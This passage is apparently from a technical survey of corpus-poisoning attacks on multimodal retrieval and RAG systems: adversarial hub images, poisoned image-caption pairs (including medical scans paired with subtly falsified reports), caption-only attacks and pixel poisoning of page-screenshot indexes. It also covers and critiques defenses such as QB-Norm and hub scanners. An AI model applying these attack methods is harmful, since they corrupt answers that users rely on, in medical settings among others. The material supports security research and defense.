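Hubs are much weaker when the query is an image. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a gallery of 200 bird photographs, one per species, with 5,724 other bird photographs as queries. Even when the attacker had full access to the encoder, a hub ranked first for only 4.1% of queries on one version of CLIP and 5.5% on ImageBind. It reached the top ten for about 90% of queries, but the top ten is easy to reach in a gallery that small.

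Their conjectured explanation is that embeddings cluster by modality. In ImageBind, two random images have an average similarity of 0.292, while a random image and a random text average only 0.014. When the query is text, all the candidate images are far from it, including the correct one, so an attacker can easily make an image that is closer. When the query is an image, the correct match is already close. This is the first kind of failure in the two-dimensional example.

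The test on Pinecone's image-search application was of this harder kind. The application used a proprietary variant of CLIP, so Zhang and colleagues built their hubs on a public version. The hubs ranked first for 7.5% of queries and reached the top five for 31.7%. Zhang and colleagues call this comparable to their simulated tests, which is true for first place, but with full access to the public model, hubs reached the top five for 61.0% of queries. Among 200 birds, a random image would reach the top five about 2.5% of the time, so the attack clearly worked without access to the proprietary model's internals. It was far less effective than the attack on caption search, though, and nobody has reported the stronger text-to-image version on a commercial system in these tests.

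### Hubs for a single concept

A universal hub is conspicuous because an advertisement that appears for every search soon attracts complaints. The attacker can instead keep the same objective but build the centroid only from queries about one subject, so that the image appears for those queries and few others. Zhang and colleagues chose the queries in two ways. For word-based hubs, they used all captions containing a given word, such as "cars". For cluster-based hubs, they sorted the 25,000 captions into 1,000 groups with similar embeddings, so a group might contain captions about mountain climbing and camping that share no words.

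Word-based hubs ranked first for 28.6% of the captions they targeted, and cluster-based hubs for 100%. Cluster-based hubs did better because the embeddings of captions in a cluster point in almost the same direction, so their centroid is close to each of them, while captions that share a word can describe very different scenes.

The attack seems to have built and tested its hubs on the same captions, which makes the 100% result less impressive. In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues built the hubs from other datasets' captions and tested them on MS COCO. Cluster-based hubs ranked first for 71.6% to 96.7% of the targeted captions, depending on the source dataset. However, the clusters were formed from both sets of captions together, so the MS COCO captions influenced which queries the attacker sampled. A real attacker would have to choose the sample without that information.

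### Correcting the scores

Search engineers have long tried to suppress natural hubs, and Zhang and colleagues tested whether one of the standard corrections also stops planted ones. They chose QB-Norm, the method of Bogolin and colleagues, which lowers the score of any image that resembles too many typical queries. The system keeps a bank of sample queries and measures how similar every stored image is to each of them. When a user searches, it replaces the similarity $s_q(j)$ between the query and image $j$ with

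$$\eta_q(j)=\frac{\exp\big(\beta\,s_q(j)\big)}{\sum_i \exp\big(\beta\,p_j(i)\big)}$$

where $p_j(i)$ is the similarity between image $j$ and the $i$-th bank query, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the correction. An image that is close to everything has a large denominator and drops down the ranking. Bogolin and colleagues found that a bank that covers the gallery poorly makes retrieval worse than no correction at all. Their version therefore applies the formula only if the top-ranked image is one that some bank query also retrieves.

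The table shows the share of MS COCO queries for which the hub ranked first or in the top ten when Zhang and colleagues tested it with ImageBind.

| Hub | Queries | Top 1, uncorrected | Top 1, QB-Norm | Top 10, uncorrected | Top 10, QB-Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | All | 85.1% | 0.0% | 99.0% | 12.2% |
| Word-based | Targeted | 28.6% | 22.9% | 61.7% | 53.6% |
| Word-based | Unrelated | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
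| Cluster-based | Targeted | 100.0% | 95.3% | 100.0% | 99.0% |
| Cluster-based | Unrelated | 8.6% | 0.1% | 18.4% | 7.6% |

QB-Norm removed universal hubs from first place entirely and slightly improved ordinary retrieval. It barely affected concept-specific hubs on the queries they targeted, because the bank represents typical queries and few of those concern the attacker's concept. If the bank has the same mix as the captions, a cluster accounts for about one query in a thousand. The sum in the hub's denominator is then close to that of an ordinary image, so the hub keeps its high score. For cluster-based hubs, the correction even helped the attacker stay hidden, because it eliminated nearly all of the hub's first-place rankings on unrelated queries.

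The good result against universal hubs also depends on a slow update, in which Zhang and colleagues recalculated the image's similarities to the whole bank as soon as they added it. A system that does this periodically has no protection against a new hub until the next update. When they tried a version more than 100 times faster, which compares each image only with its nearest bank queries, universal hubs reached the top ten for 45.2% of queries. Later corrections such as *Balance Act* (2023) and *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025) add a second bank that represents the stored items. Zhang and colleagues consider *Balance Act* a minor variation on QB-Norm, but they did not test it.

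Compressing, blurring or otherwise altering the images is an imperfect defense. In the same study, common alterations lowered clean top-1 retrieval by an average of 14.1%, and hubs that the attacker had designed to withstand them still ranked first for 24.6% of queries on ImageBind.

### Scanning for hubs

A defender can also look for hubs and remove them. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner from Cisco that runs thousands of sample queries against a collection and flags items that come back unusually often, or for unusually varied queries. Habler and colleagues tested it on collections of about 5,000 items with ten planted hubs, built with the objective of Zhang and colleagues. Nine of the hubs were among the ten items ranked most suspicious, and all ten were among the top 20. But the hubs' embeddings were optimized directly, without using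 an image or a pixel limit. Hubs made from real images can't get quite as close to the center, so they should stand out somewhat less.

Hubs aimed at one subject were harder to find. Habler and colleagues planted ten in a collection that also held 15 harmless universal hubs. The harmless hubs filled all ten places on the reviewer's list, so the scan caught none of the planted ones. When the scan used only queries from the targeted subject, it caught all ten. The defender therefore has to scan every subject separately or know which one to check.

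Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *When Global Gating Is Enough*, reach the opposite conclusion for text collections. Before a document enters the index, their system counts how many of 5,571 test queries would return it among their top ten results, and quarantines it if the count exceeds a threshold. This check caught every universal hub and, at the main setting, every concept-specific one. Adding a separate check for each subject did not help. They attribute this to the uneven spread of embeddings. The center of each subject's queries points in roughly the same direction as the center of all queries, so a document that moves toward one also moves toward the other. When they forced a hub to stay inconspicuous overall, it also stopped working on its own subject, reaching only 7% of its target queries at one such setting.

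The two findings differ mostly because the defenders choose what to inspect in different ways. Habler and colleagues review a fixed number of items, so harmless hubs can crowd out planted ones. Pathak and Sharma set a low threshold and quarantine every item retrieved for more than roughly four of the 5,571 queries. Their check also flagged 86% of natural hubs, which are legitimate documents, and someone has to sort these out by looking at their source. It missed an effective hub among research papers on COVID-19, a small, isolated subject for which they had only 50 queries.

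Neither study establishes how easily a defender could find concept-specific image hubs, but Zhang and colleagues' figures give a rough idea. Without QB-Norm, a cluster-based hub ranked first for 8.6% of unrelated queries, or about 2,150 captions. That is about 20 times as many as the strongest natural hub, so simply counting first-place rankings would expose it. A word-based hub ranked first for only about 50 unrelated captions, well within the natural range.

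### What retrieval leaves undone

In an image search without a generator, a hub causes harm as soon as it appears in the results, because the user sees the advertisement. In a RAG system, appearing in the results meets only the retrieval condition, and the hub must also affect the generated answer. Zhang and colleagues measured only rankings and left RAG systems to future work.

A hub can still push the correct image out of the generator's input, depending on how many images the system passes on. In the MS COCO test, the correct image ranked first for 48.4% of queries before the attack and 10.9% after. It was in the top five for 72.7% before and 69.6% after, since one hub takes up only one place. A generator that receives five images would therefore get the correct one almost as often as before, along with an irrelevant advertisement that should not affect its answer. Several hubs could fill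 more places, and Zhang and colleagues note that planting more than one would be easy.

Changing the answers is harder, because a single image would have to mislead the generator on thousands of different questions. A false detail, such as a red lighthouse door, matters only to someone who asks about the door. An attacker could start with an image that contains a written instruction, but the generator might not follow it. The global attack in *MM-PoisonRAG* targets both retrieval and generation, with a planted item meant to spoil the answers to all queries. Caption-based retrieval would probably stop the hub before it reached the generator. The captioning model would most likely describe the advertisement as an advertisement, and that description would match few of the questions that the altered pixels were meant to attract.

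## Poisoned image-text pairs

Many corpora store each image together with text, such as a caption, a product description or an encyclopedia section. An attacker who writes both parts doesn't need one image to meet both the retrieval and generation conditions. The image, sometimes with help from its caption, gets the entry retrieved, and the text states the false answer. This attack fails if the system doesn't pass the attacker's text to the generator.

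### Why half a pair fails

*Spa-VLM* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attacks a system in which the user asks a question about a photograph they supply. The retriever compares the photograph with the stored images and returns the text attached to the closest ones. A reranker model then re-sorts these texts by comparing each with an embedding that combines the photograph and the question. The language model receives the best texts, but none of the stored images.

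Attacks that planted only text failed every time on this system, because text without a matching image never reached the shortlist. Images planted without false text reached the shortlist but gave the language model nothing false to repeat. Planting malicious images and malicious texts as separate entries was also ineffective, because the text has to be in the same entry as the image.

Each half of the pair therefore has its own objective. If $x$ is the user's photograph, $q$ the question, and $(I_p,T_p)$ the planted image and text, the attacker looks for

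$$\max_{I_p}\ \mathrm{sim}\big(E_v(I_p),E_v(x)\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_{T_p}\ \mathrm{sim}\big(F(x,q),E_t(T_p)\big)$$

where $F$ is the part of the reranker that combines photograph and question. The attacker doesn't know which photograph a user will submit, so the method collects pictures of the same kind of thing and moves the planted image's embedding toward theirs with faint noise. A vision-language model rewrites the text repeatedly until it both ranks well and leads to the chosen answer. In one example, the target is a photograph of a protected animal, and the false answer is that people commonly eat it.

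With five entries per question, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time in corpora of 100,000 and 2 million entries. Yu and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the parameters of both the retriever and the reranker, arguing that both are often public models.

### Two ways to build the image

*Poisoned-MRAG*, by Liu and colleagues, also attacks systems that answer questions about a user's photograph. Papers since 2026 have cited it as *MRAG-Corrupter*. Its planted text resembles the two-part passages of Zou and colleagues. It repeats the user's question and adds a passage, written by a language model, that supports the false answer. When Liu and colleagues removed parts of the attack one at a time, they found that the repeated question also helps with retrieval, so the text shares that task with the image.

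They build the image in two ways, named after terms in research on poisoned training data, where a label is "dirty" if it doesn't fit its example. In the dirty-label version, the attacker attaches the false text to a copy of the user's photograph. No stored image can match the query photograph better than a copy of it, so this version needs no access to the retriever. But the attacker must know the photograph in advance, and anyone familiar with its subject can see that the text is wrong.

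The clean-label version begins with a picture that the false text describes correctly. Suppose a visitor to the harbour museum photographs its lighthouse and asks which town it belongs to. The attacker chooses a picture of a lighthouse in another town, describes it accurately, and adds noise $\delta$ until the encoder places it near the visitor's photograph:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathrm{sim}\big(E_v(I_b+\delta),E_v(x)\big)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\frac{32}{255}$$

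Here $I_b$ is the picture of the other lighthouse. A curator who inspects the entry finds a photograph with a true caption. The attacker needs access to the image encoder to calculate the noise.

The attack reached a success rate of up to 98% with five planted pairs per question in a corpus of 481,782 pairs, and it outperformed the existing methods that Liu and colleagues compared it with. The planted pairs can fill all three places in the results, so the generator may receive no genuine items. The 98% rate is therefore weak evidence of how well the attack works when the generator receives both planted and genuine items.

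### One pair against one question

Ha, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *MM-POISONRAG*, tested the harder case, in which the attacker plants a single pair per question. The user asks a text-only question. A CLIP retriever compares it with the stored images only and returns the one to five image-caption pairs that match best. In some set-ups, a vision-language model then reranks the five by how likely it is to answer "Yes" when asked whether each is relevant. The generator receives one pair for questions from MultimodalQA (MMQA) and two for those from WebQA, both public benchmarks.

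The localized attack targets one question. GPT-4 generates a wrong answer and a matching caption, and the image generator Stable Diffusion draws a picture from the caption. For a question about the color of a singer's black gala dress, the attacker might choose "white" and generate a caption and picture of a white dress. This version needs no access to the system. In the second version, the attacker has access to the retriever and adjusts the picture over 50 steps to increase its similarity to the question. The table gives results for MMQA with the open model LLaVA as reranker and generator.

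| Attacker's access | Reranker | Planted pair retrieved | Correct pair retrieved | Attacker's answer given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 36.0% | 53.6% | 22.4% |
| None | Sees image and caption | 55.2% | 37.6% | 40.0% |
| Retriever | None | 88.8% | 8.8% | 56.8% |
| Retriever | Sees image and caption | 74.4% | 23.2% | 48.8% |

Before the attack, the system without a reranker retrieved the correct pair for 83.2% of questions and answered 59.2% correctly. With access to the retriever, the attacker reduced these figures to 8.8% and 11.2%.

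The reranker helps an attacker who has no access to the retriever. This attacker's image-text pair often fails to rank first but may reach the top five, where a caption written for the question makes it look relevant. The reranker hinders an attacker who has optimized the image, because the pair already ranks first in most cases and the optimization does not raise the reranker's score.

Ha and colleagues kept only questions that both of their models had answered wrongly without retrieval, which left 125 of 229 MMQA questions. This may make the attack look stronger than it would be elsewhere, because a model that knows the answer might resist a false picture more often. The count of attacker's answers also includes some that the attack didn't cause. In a control run where the system never retrieved the planted pair, the model still gave the attacker's answer to 4.8% of questions. The abstract's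 figure of 56% "even under restricted access" refers to an attacker with access to the retriever. Without any access, the best result was 46.4%.

On WebQA the optimized picture was retrieved for 99.8% of questions, but the generator gave the attacker's answer only 23.0% of the time. Ha and colleagues attribute this to the second item in the generator's input, which is often genuine and can still lead the model to the right answer. That may be part of the reason, but correct items were rarely available, with a recall of 10.9%. The benchmark is also hard for these models, which scored only 26.0% before the attack. The version of the attack without access to the retriever had a retrieval rate of only 58.1% but produced the attacker's answer almost as often (19.4%), so retrieval was evidently not what limited the attack on this benchmark.

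### One entry against every question

The global attack in the same paper is meant to spoil the answers to all questions. As with a hub image, the attacker moves the planted image's embedding toward the center of the question embeddings. Zhang and colleagues hid their hubs in ordinary pictures, but Ha and colleagues start from random noise, so a person who looked at the entry would see static. Ha and colleagues also optimize the image on the same questions they later use to test it.

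The two versions differ in what the attacker can reach. With access to the retriever alone, the attacker plants five entries, each with a caption that asserts its relevance to any query in order to get past the reranker. With access to the retriever, reranker and generator, the attacker plants one entry and optimizes its image against all three. If $I$ is the planted image, $T$ its caption and $X_i$ the rest of the generator's input for question $q_i$, the image maximizes a weighted sum of

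$$\sum_i \cos\big(E_v(I),E_t(q_i)\big),\qquad \sum_i \log P(\text{Yes}\mid q_i,I,T),\qquad \sum_i \log P(\text{sorry}\mid q_i,I,T,X_i)$$

The first sum raises the image in the search ranking, the second gets it past the reranker, and the third makes the generator answer every question with "sorry". In this version, the pixels cause the harmful output and the text has little effect.

Five planted entries cut the recall of correct items to 1.6% on MMQA and 0.0% on WebQA, with or without a reranker. The reranker had little chance of helping because it selects from only five candidates, and the planted entries could fill all of those places. With LLaVA and no reranker, accuracy fell from 59.2% to 8.8% on MMQA and from 26.0% to 13.4% on WebQA.

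The single entry was retrieved less reliably but often did more damage once retrieved. On WebQA, accuracy fell to 0.4% even though the generator still received nearly half of the correct items. Ha and colleagues conclude that minimal access is enough for maximum damage. Their recall figures support this, but in eight of the 12 set-ups they report, the single entry optimized with full access led to lower accuracy. The two versions also differ in the number of entries, so the comparison can't separate the effect of access from the effect of entry count.

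The headline result, 0% accuracy from one planted entry, comes from a single set-up, with Qwen-VL-Chat as both reranker and generator on WebQA. On MMQA, accuracy after the same kind of attack ranged from 1.6% to 23.2%. When LLaVA did the reranking and Qwen-VL-Chat the generating, the attack lowered MMQA accuracy only from 49.6% to 47.2%, even though the attacker had optimized the image for both models. The five entries built with access to the retriever alone still reduced it to 8.8%.

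### Classes of pictures and medical scans

In *PoisonedEye*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) plant one entry to target a single query. A second version of the attack extends the effect to a whole class of similar queries. Like Yu and colleagues, they study systems that match a user's picture with stored pictures.

*Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes an attack that doesn't target particular questions, on a system that retrieves earlier scans similar to the user's, together with their reports. It is hard to make a hub work here because chest X-rays of different people look much alike, so many genuine images are close to any query. The attacker therefore aims at many small targets.

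The method sorts a sample of similar scans into 40 clusters and averages the embeddings of the 50 images closest to each cluster's center. For each cluster, it takes a real scan whose embedding is close to this average and optimizes the scan for 500 steps to bring it closer, with a perturbation limit of 16/255. An attacker who can't see inside the encoder can estimate which direction to change the scan by trying small random changes and comparing similarity scores. This requires a copy of the encoder or a service that reveals the scores. The 40 planted scans made up less than 1% of the corpus.

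The accompanying text has to mislead models that have medical knowledge and may reject an obvious error. GPT-5 therefore rewrote the genuine reports to stay within the range of opinions a doctor might hold. It changed the stated severity of a finding, replaced the diagnosis with another that shares its visual signs, or altered the follow-up advice.

Across five generators and four kinds of task, the attack reduced performance by 8.78% on average compared with clean retrieval. The average is modest because the attack had a strong effect on queries that retrieved a planted entry and little effect on the rest. On one set of tissue images, GPT-5 scored 92.0 with clean retrieval, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Under attack, it scored 77.4 with one retriever and 68.6 with another. On the queries that retrieved a planted entry, it scored 0, compared with 45.4 without any retrieval.

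Individual scores in the results table are less reliable than the average, because the clean scores are averaged over retrievers and the attacked scores are not. For example, on one set of yes-or-no questions, Gemini 2.5 scored 76.1 under attack and 72.6 without it. Planting more entries would make the attack much stronger, since retrieval success approached 100% when the attacker controlled 8% of the corpus, but few attackers could plant that many unnoticed.

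This study also tested the optimized scans and the false reports separately. The generators' performance clearly recovered when the attacker kept the optimized scans but restored the original reports, and also when the attacker kept the false reports but left the scans unoptimized. The attack on this pipeline therefore needed both the optimized scans and the false reports.

### Changing only the caption

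In the attack from *Hidden in the Metadata*, the attacker leaves the picture as it is. This can work because the target system counts the caption in its search score. With $t$ for the caption and $\alpha$ for a weight between 0 and 1, an entry scores

$$\mathrm{score}(q,I,t)=\alpha\,\mathrm{sim}\big(E_t(q),E_v(I)\big)+(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{sim}\big(E_t(q),E_t(t)\big)$$

Suppose the museum's close-up of the lighthouse has a similarity of 0.34 to the visitor's question, and its true caption has a similarity of 0.60. An attacker adds a second entry with the same photograph and a false caption whose similarity is 0.80. With $\alpha=0.5$, the genuine entry scores 0.47 and the planted one 0.57. With $\alpha=1$, the caption doesn't count, and the two entries tie at 0.34.

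A caption that merely repeated the question would score well but might look odd next to the picture, and some systems check whether the two fit. The method therefore searches for

$$\max_t\ \mathrm{sim}\big(E_t(q),E_t(t)\big)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \mathrm{sim}\big(E_v(I),E_t(t)\big)\ge\tau$$

where $\tau$ is the lowest acceptable match between caption and picture. GPT-4.1 mini writes a batch of captions that all contain the false claim, the attacker discards those below $\tau$, and the remaining caption closest to the question goes into the corpus. The paper treats the attacker as having no knowledge of the retriever, so the encoder that measures these similarities has to be a stand-in.

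The highest reported attack success rate is 91.6%, on MMQA with the SigLIP retriever. SigLIP found the correct item for only 15.2% of questions before the attack, so a planted caption had little competition. With the other three retrievers, which found the correct item for 69% to 98% of questions, the success rate was 36.6% to 53.0%.

Even these figures may be too high, because the success measure counts any answer that appears word for word in the planted caption, whether or not the system retrieved that caption. On WebQA with SigLIP, the system retrieved the planted caption for 11.4% of questions, but the reported success rates were 25.4% and 24.2% with the two generators. More than half of those successes can't have come from the planted caption. The drop in correct answers is a better measure of the attack's effect, and it was large in many set-ups. With CLIP and LLaVA, accuracy fell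 from 38.3% to 7.9% on WebQA and from 59.6% to 41.3% on MMQA.

These results also limit Yu and colleagues' claim that single-modality attacks fail completely against multimodal RAG. Text-only attacks fail when the system searches only by image, but they can succeed when captions count toward the retrieval score.

### Whether the text reaches the generator

The reports in the medical study and the texts of Yu and colleagues must have reached the generator, because changing them changed the answers. Evidence from Ha and colleagues suggests that their false captions did not. In one control experiment, they paired the false caption with the genuine image, so that the planted entry tied with the correct one in the image search. The system retrieved the planted entry for 43.2% of MMQA questions, but the generator gave the attacker's answer only 4.8% of the time, the same rate as with a blank image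 that the system never retrieved. Accuracy stayed at 60.0%.

There are two possible explanations. The pipeline may have used captions only for reranking and given the generator just the image, or the generator may have received both and followed the image, which showed the truth. *Hidden in the Metadata* is roughly comparable because it used the same benchmark, the same family of retriever and generator, and a similar false caption on an unchanged image. Its system retrieved the planted entry about as often (40.4%), but its generator definitely received the caption, and accuracy dropped by 18 points. This favors the first explanation but doesn't settle the matter, because the two studies used different sets of questions and wrote their captions differently.

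Under either explanation, the localized attack of Ha and colleagues reverses the usual roles of image and caption. The image shows the false answer, the white dress, while the caption mainly helps the pair get past the reranker. Ha and colleagues conclude that the attack works because it changes image and caption together. Their controls show only that the image has to change, because none pairs a false image with a true caption.

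Whether an attacker's text reaches the generator depends on how the system stores and passes on its items:

| Type of system | What happens to the attacker's text |
|---|---|
| Finds similar images and passes on the attached text | The generator receives it |
| Scores image and caption together and passes on both | The generator receives it, along with the image |
| Uses captions for search or reranking and passes on only the image | It can affect the ranking but not the answer |
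| Writes its own captions for stored images | The machine-written caption replaces it |
| Stores photographs without text | The attacker has nowhere to put it |
| Stores each page as a picture | The generator can read it only if it is visible on the page |

Poisoned pairs mainly threaten systems of the first two types. They suit product listings, encyclopedias and medical archives, where the text is often the reason for storing the image. The third type is easy to overlook because documentation may mention captions without specifying which component reads them. Caption-based retrieval is less exposed than its name suggests if a captioning model writes the descriptions.

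The page-screenshot indexes that *One Pic is All it Takes* attacks have no separate text field, and neither do many photo collections. An attacker there has to put everything into the pixels, either by optimizing one image for both conditions or by editing a visible fact, as Liang and colleagues do. This is harder, but it helps the attacker evade filters that read only text, which can inspect a planted caption but not an altered photograph.

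Which half of a pair an attacker controls can also depend on their access. A marketplace may check product photographs but let sellers write any caption, which suits the caption attack. Someone who buys an expired domain controls only the picture, so any false answer would have to come from it.

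## Attacks on indexes of page screenshots

An index of page screenshots has no captions for an attacker to write, so a planted page's rank depends on its pixels. Those pixels usually show text, which the encoder can recognize. The attacker can therefore try to raise the page's rank by changing pixels in ways that mean nothing to a person, or by writing ordinary words on the page.

### Why systems store pages as pictures

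To index a PDF, software usually extracts the words, using optical character recognition (OCR) for scanned pages, then finds titles and tables, cuts the text into chunks, and sometimes uses a model to caption the figures. Each step can introduce errors, and most of the layout is lost. DSE, the method introduced in *Unifying Multimodal Retrieval via Document Screenshot Embedding* (Ma, Lin and colleagues, 2024), skips these steps and encodes a screenshot of the page.

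On 1.27 million screenshots of Wikipedia articles, the retriever DSE (Document Screenshot Embedding) ranked a page containing the answer first for 46.2% of questions, compared with 29.5% for keyword search. A retriever that started from the same model but read extracted text reached 50.6%, so using screenshots reduced accuracy somewhat on plain articles. Screenshots worked better than text on a collection of 50,714 slides. DSE scored 75.3 there on nDCG@10, a measure from 0 to 100 of how near the top the right items appear, and the best text method scored 59.3.

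### One vector per page, or one per patch

DSE turns a whole page into one vector. A vision encoder divides the screenshot into small patches, a language model processes them in sequence, and its state at the end of the sequence becomes the page's embedding. DSE scores a page against a question by the cosine similarity of their embeddings.

Faysse, Sibille and colleagues (2024), in *ColPali*, keep a separate vector for each patch. Their model, also called ColPali, stores 1,024 patch vectors per page and six more from a short fixed prompt. Each has 128 numbers, which adds up to 257.5 KB per page. The question likewise gets one vector per token. With $q_1,\dots,q_m$ for the token vectors and $d_1,\dots,d_n$ for the page vectors, the score is

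$$\mathrm{MaxSim}(q,d)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ \max_{1\le j\le n}\ q_i\cdot d_j$$

The score is the sum of each token's similarity to its best-matching patch. On ViDoRe, a benchmark of ten page collections, ColPali averaged 81.3 on nDCG@5. A version that averaged the patches into one vector scored 58.8, and the best text pipeline scored 67.0. *Reproducibility, Replicability, and Insights into Visual Document Retrieval with Late Interaction* (2025) confirms that late interaction matters for these results.

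Suppose the harbour museum also indexes its guidebook as page pictures, and the visitor's question about the lighthouse door comes down to three tokens. The guidebook page has four patches, with invented similarities:

| Query token | Word "lighthouse" | Photo of the door | Word "green" | Blank margin | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lighthouse | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| door | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
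| colour | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The page scores 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.5 = 2.2. An advertisement for the gift shop has four patches, each with a similarity of 0.2 to every token, so it scores 0.6.

### What an attacker gains from one patch

Now let the attacker alter one patch of the advertisement so that it resembles all three tokens at once. If the token vectors and the patch vector $d$ have length 1, and every pair of tokens has similarity $\rho$, then the most that one patch can contribute is

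$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} q_i\cdot d\ \le\ \Big\lVert\sum_{i=1}^{m} q_i\Big\rVert=\sqrt{m+m(m-1)\rho}$$

For three tokens with $\rho=0.5$, this limit is 2.45, or 0.82 per token. A single patch would be enough for the advertisement to outrank the guidebook page. With unrelated tokens ($\rho=0$), the limit drops to 1.73 and one patch is no longer enough. The attacker can then alter more patches so that each matches a different token, for a total of up to 3.

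Because the score uses the maximum, patches that match nothing also don't lower it, so the attacker can leave the rest of the advertisement unchanged. In a single-vector system, the advertisement's own content influences the one embedding that represents the page.

For a handful of similar questions, late interaction should be easier to attack than a single vector, because different patches can match different questions while a single vector has to compromise among them. Over thousands of questions, the attacker's best plan is to group all the query tokens and aim one patch at the center of each group, creating a thousand small hubs on one page. But genuine pages also have a thousand vectors, and the right page often contains the question's rare words exactly, while the attacker's patch for a large group only roughly matches each token in it. The formula alone doesn't determine which effect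 is larger.

The language model in ColPali lets every patch influence every other, so an attacker can't set the patch vectors independently, and a change in one corner of the page can move vectors elsewhere.

### Three ways to alter a screenshot

Zhuang, Khramtsova and colleagues (2025), in *Document Screenshot Retrievers are Vulnerable to Pixel Poisoning Attacks*, tested both designs with full access to the retrievers' weights, using a DSE model built on the 2-billion-parameter Qwen2 and version 1.2 of ColPali. Each attack modifies a seed page over 3,000 steps to raise its similarity to a set of sample questions. One page takes about ten minutes for DSE and 20 for ColPali on a single high-end GPU.

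In direct optimization, the attack changes the page's own pixels. In noise optimization, it learns a separate layer of noise and adds it to the page. Mask optimization shrinks the page slightly, puts a white border around it and changes only the border, so all the original content remains.

None of the three methods has a perturbation budget like the 16/255 of the hub attacks. Pixels only have to stay within the valid range. To limit the damage to the page, direct and noise optimization can update only the most influential pixels at each step, for example the top 1%. The chosen pixels may differ between steps, so the finished page can have many more than 1% of its pixels altered. Mask optimization instead limits the size of the border. On a screenshot of 980 by 980 pixels, the size Ma and colleagues used, a border covering 20% of the area would be about 52 pixels wide.

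### Ten questions, then thousands

Zhuang and colleagues used the Wikipedia screenshots from Ma and colleagues as their main collection. As seeds, they chose the 100 pages that ranked lowest across all the test questions, at about position 1.2 million.

In the easiest test, the attacker knew the questions. Zhuang and colleagues took ten test questions, had ChatGPT write nine similar ones for each, and optimized every seed page for each group of ten. The planted page always ranked first, for both retrievers and all three methods. It still reached the top five for every question when the attack updated only 0.5% to 1% of the pixels per step, or used a 3% border. Attacks on ColPali needed smaller changes than attacks on DSE, as expected from the formula.

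In the second test, the attacker optimized one page on the roughly 30,000 training questions, and Zhuang and colleagues tested it on 3,610 unseen questions of the same kind. The table shows how often the page ranked first or in the top ten, averaged over the 100 seeds, when the attacker could change every pixel or only a 20% border.

| Method | DSE, first | DSE, top ten | ColPali, first | ColPali, top ten |
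|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.8% | 41.9% | 10.3% | 26.4% |
| Noise | 11.4% | 41.0% | 2.1% | 8.9% |
| Mask | 10.8% | 40.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% |

ColPali was now harder to attack than DSE. Zhuang and colleagues attribute this to its more complex matching, which fits the argument about rare words. But the two retrievers also use different underlying models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of late interaction. The low figures for noise on ColPali may be due more to the optimization method than to the retriever, since direct optimization can change the same pixels and did about three times as well.

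*Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (Zhong, Huang and colleagues, 2023) reports a roughly comparable attack on ColBERT, the text retrieval model whose scoring method ColPali uses. Planting fifty passages of 250 tokens succeeded on 20.1% of test questions, and 50-token passages were much less effective. Zhong, Huang and colleagues suggest that the summed score makes the model less sensitive to any single token. Longer passages also give the attacker more vectors to assign. A single planted page reached ColPali's top ten more often than the fifty passages succeeded against ColBERT. This supports the claim by Zhuang and colleagues that screenshot retrievers are more vulnerable than text retrievers, though the two studies searched different collections.

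### Carrying the attack to other collections

The third test moved the planted page into ViDoRe, whose questions and documents the attacker had never seen. When optimized directly against DSE, one page reached the top five for 69.2% of questions about scanned industry documents and 52.8% of questions about infographics. For ColPali, the rates were 20.2% and 36.6%. The attack almost never worked against either retriever on financial reports and French environmental reports.

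The high rates exceed the 32.4% that the same attack on DSE achieved on familiar questions, even though this test is harder. Collection size probably explains much of the difference. The scanned-document and infographic collections have 500 pages each, compared with 1.2 million Wikipedia screenshots, so far fewer genuine pages compete for the top five results.

Zhuang and colleagues suggest that the attacks failed because the collections differ from English Wikipedia, and they point to the French reports. Language can't be the whole reason, because the attack on ColPali reached 15.4% on a set of French tables, and the financial reports are in English. Planting more pages raised the rate in most collections. With 100 planted pages, the rate for DSE on scanned documents rose to 89.4%, but those pages then made up a sixth of the collection.

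### What a reader would notice

Zhuang and colleagues judged noise optimization the least conspicuous, because the page looks blurry, as if it had not finished loading. Direct optimization leaves concentrated patches of noise, and a 20% border is easy to see. They inspected the pages themselves and did not test them with readers.

An attacker can target a few known questions with changes that a reader would barely notice. For thousands of unseen questions, none of the methods worked well without visibly damaging the page, so the 41.9% and 26.4% figures come from pages that look wrong. Visible damage may matter less in a RAG system than in a search engine, since a user who reads only the generated answer may never open the page. The study measured rankings and did not include a generator.

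### Writing words on the page

An attacker can also do without optimization by putting the question's words on the page. *A model and package for German ColBERT* (2025) explains MaxSim as a softened form of keyword matching. If similarity were 1 for identical words and 0 otherwise, the score would count how many words of the question appear on the page. Screenshot retrievers can read those words in the image. For a question about the hour with the highest electricity generation, ColPali matched the token "hour" to "hourly" and "hours", and to the time axis of a chart.

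A page that contains the user's question, or words people are likely to use, should score well even if the attacker has no access to the retriever. *One Pic is All it Takes* found that images with visible text from commercial image generators often ranked highly for a single question but failed for groups of five questions.

| | Altered pixels | Added words |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the retriever | Weights, in the published attack | None |
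| A person looking at the page | Sees blur, noise or a border, if the change is strong | Can read the words |
| OCR | Finds no added words | Extracts the added words |
| Many unrelated questions | Works in part | Would need a great many words |

A planted page could print common questions without looking suspicious, even though OCR can read them, because manuals and help pages often do the same.

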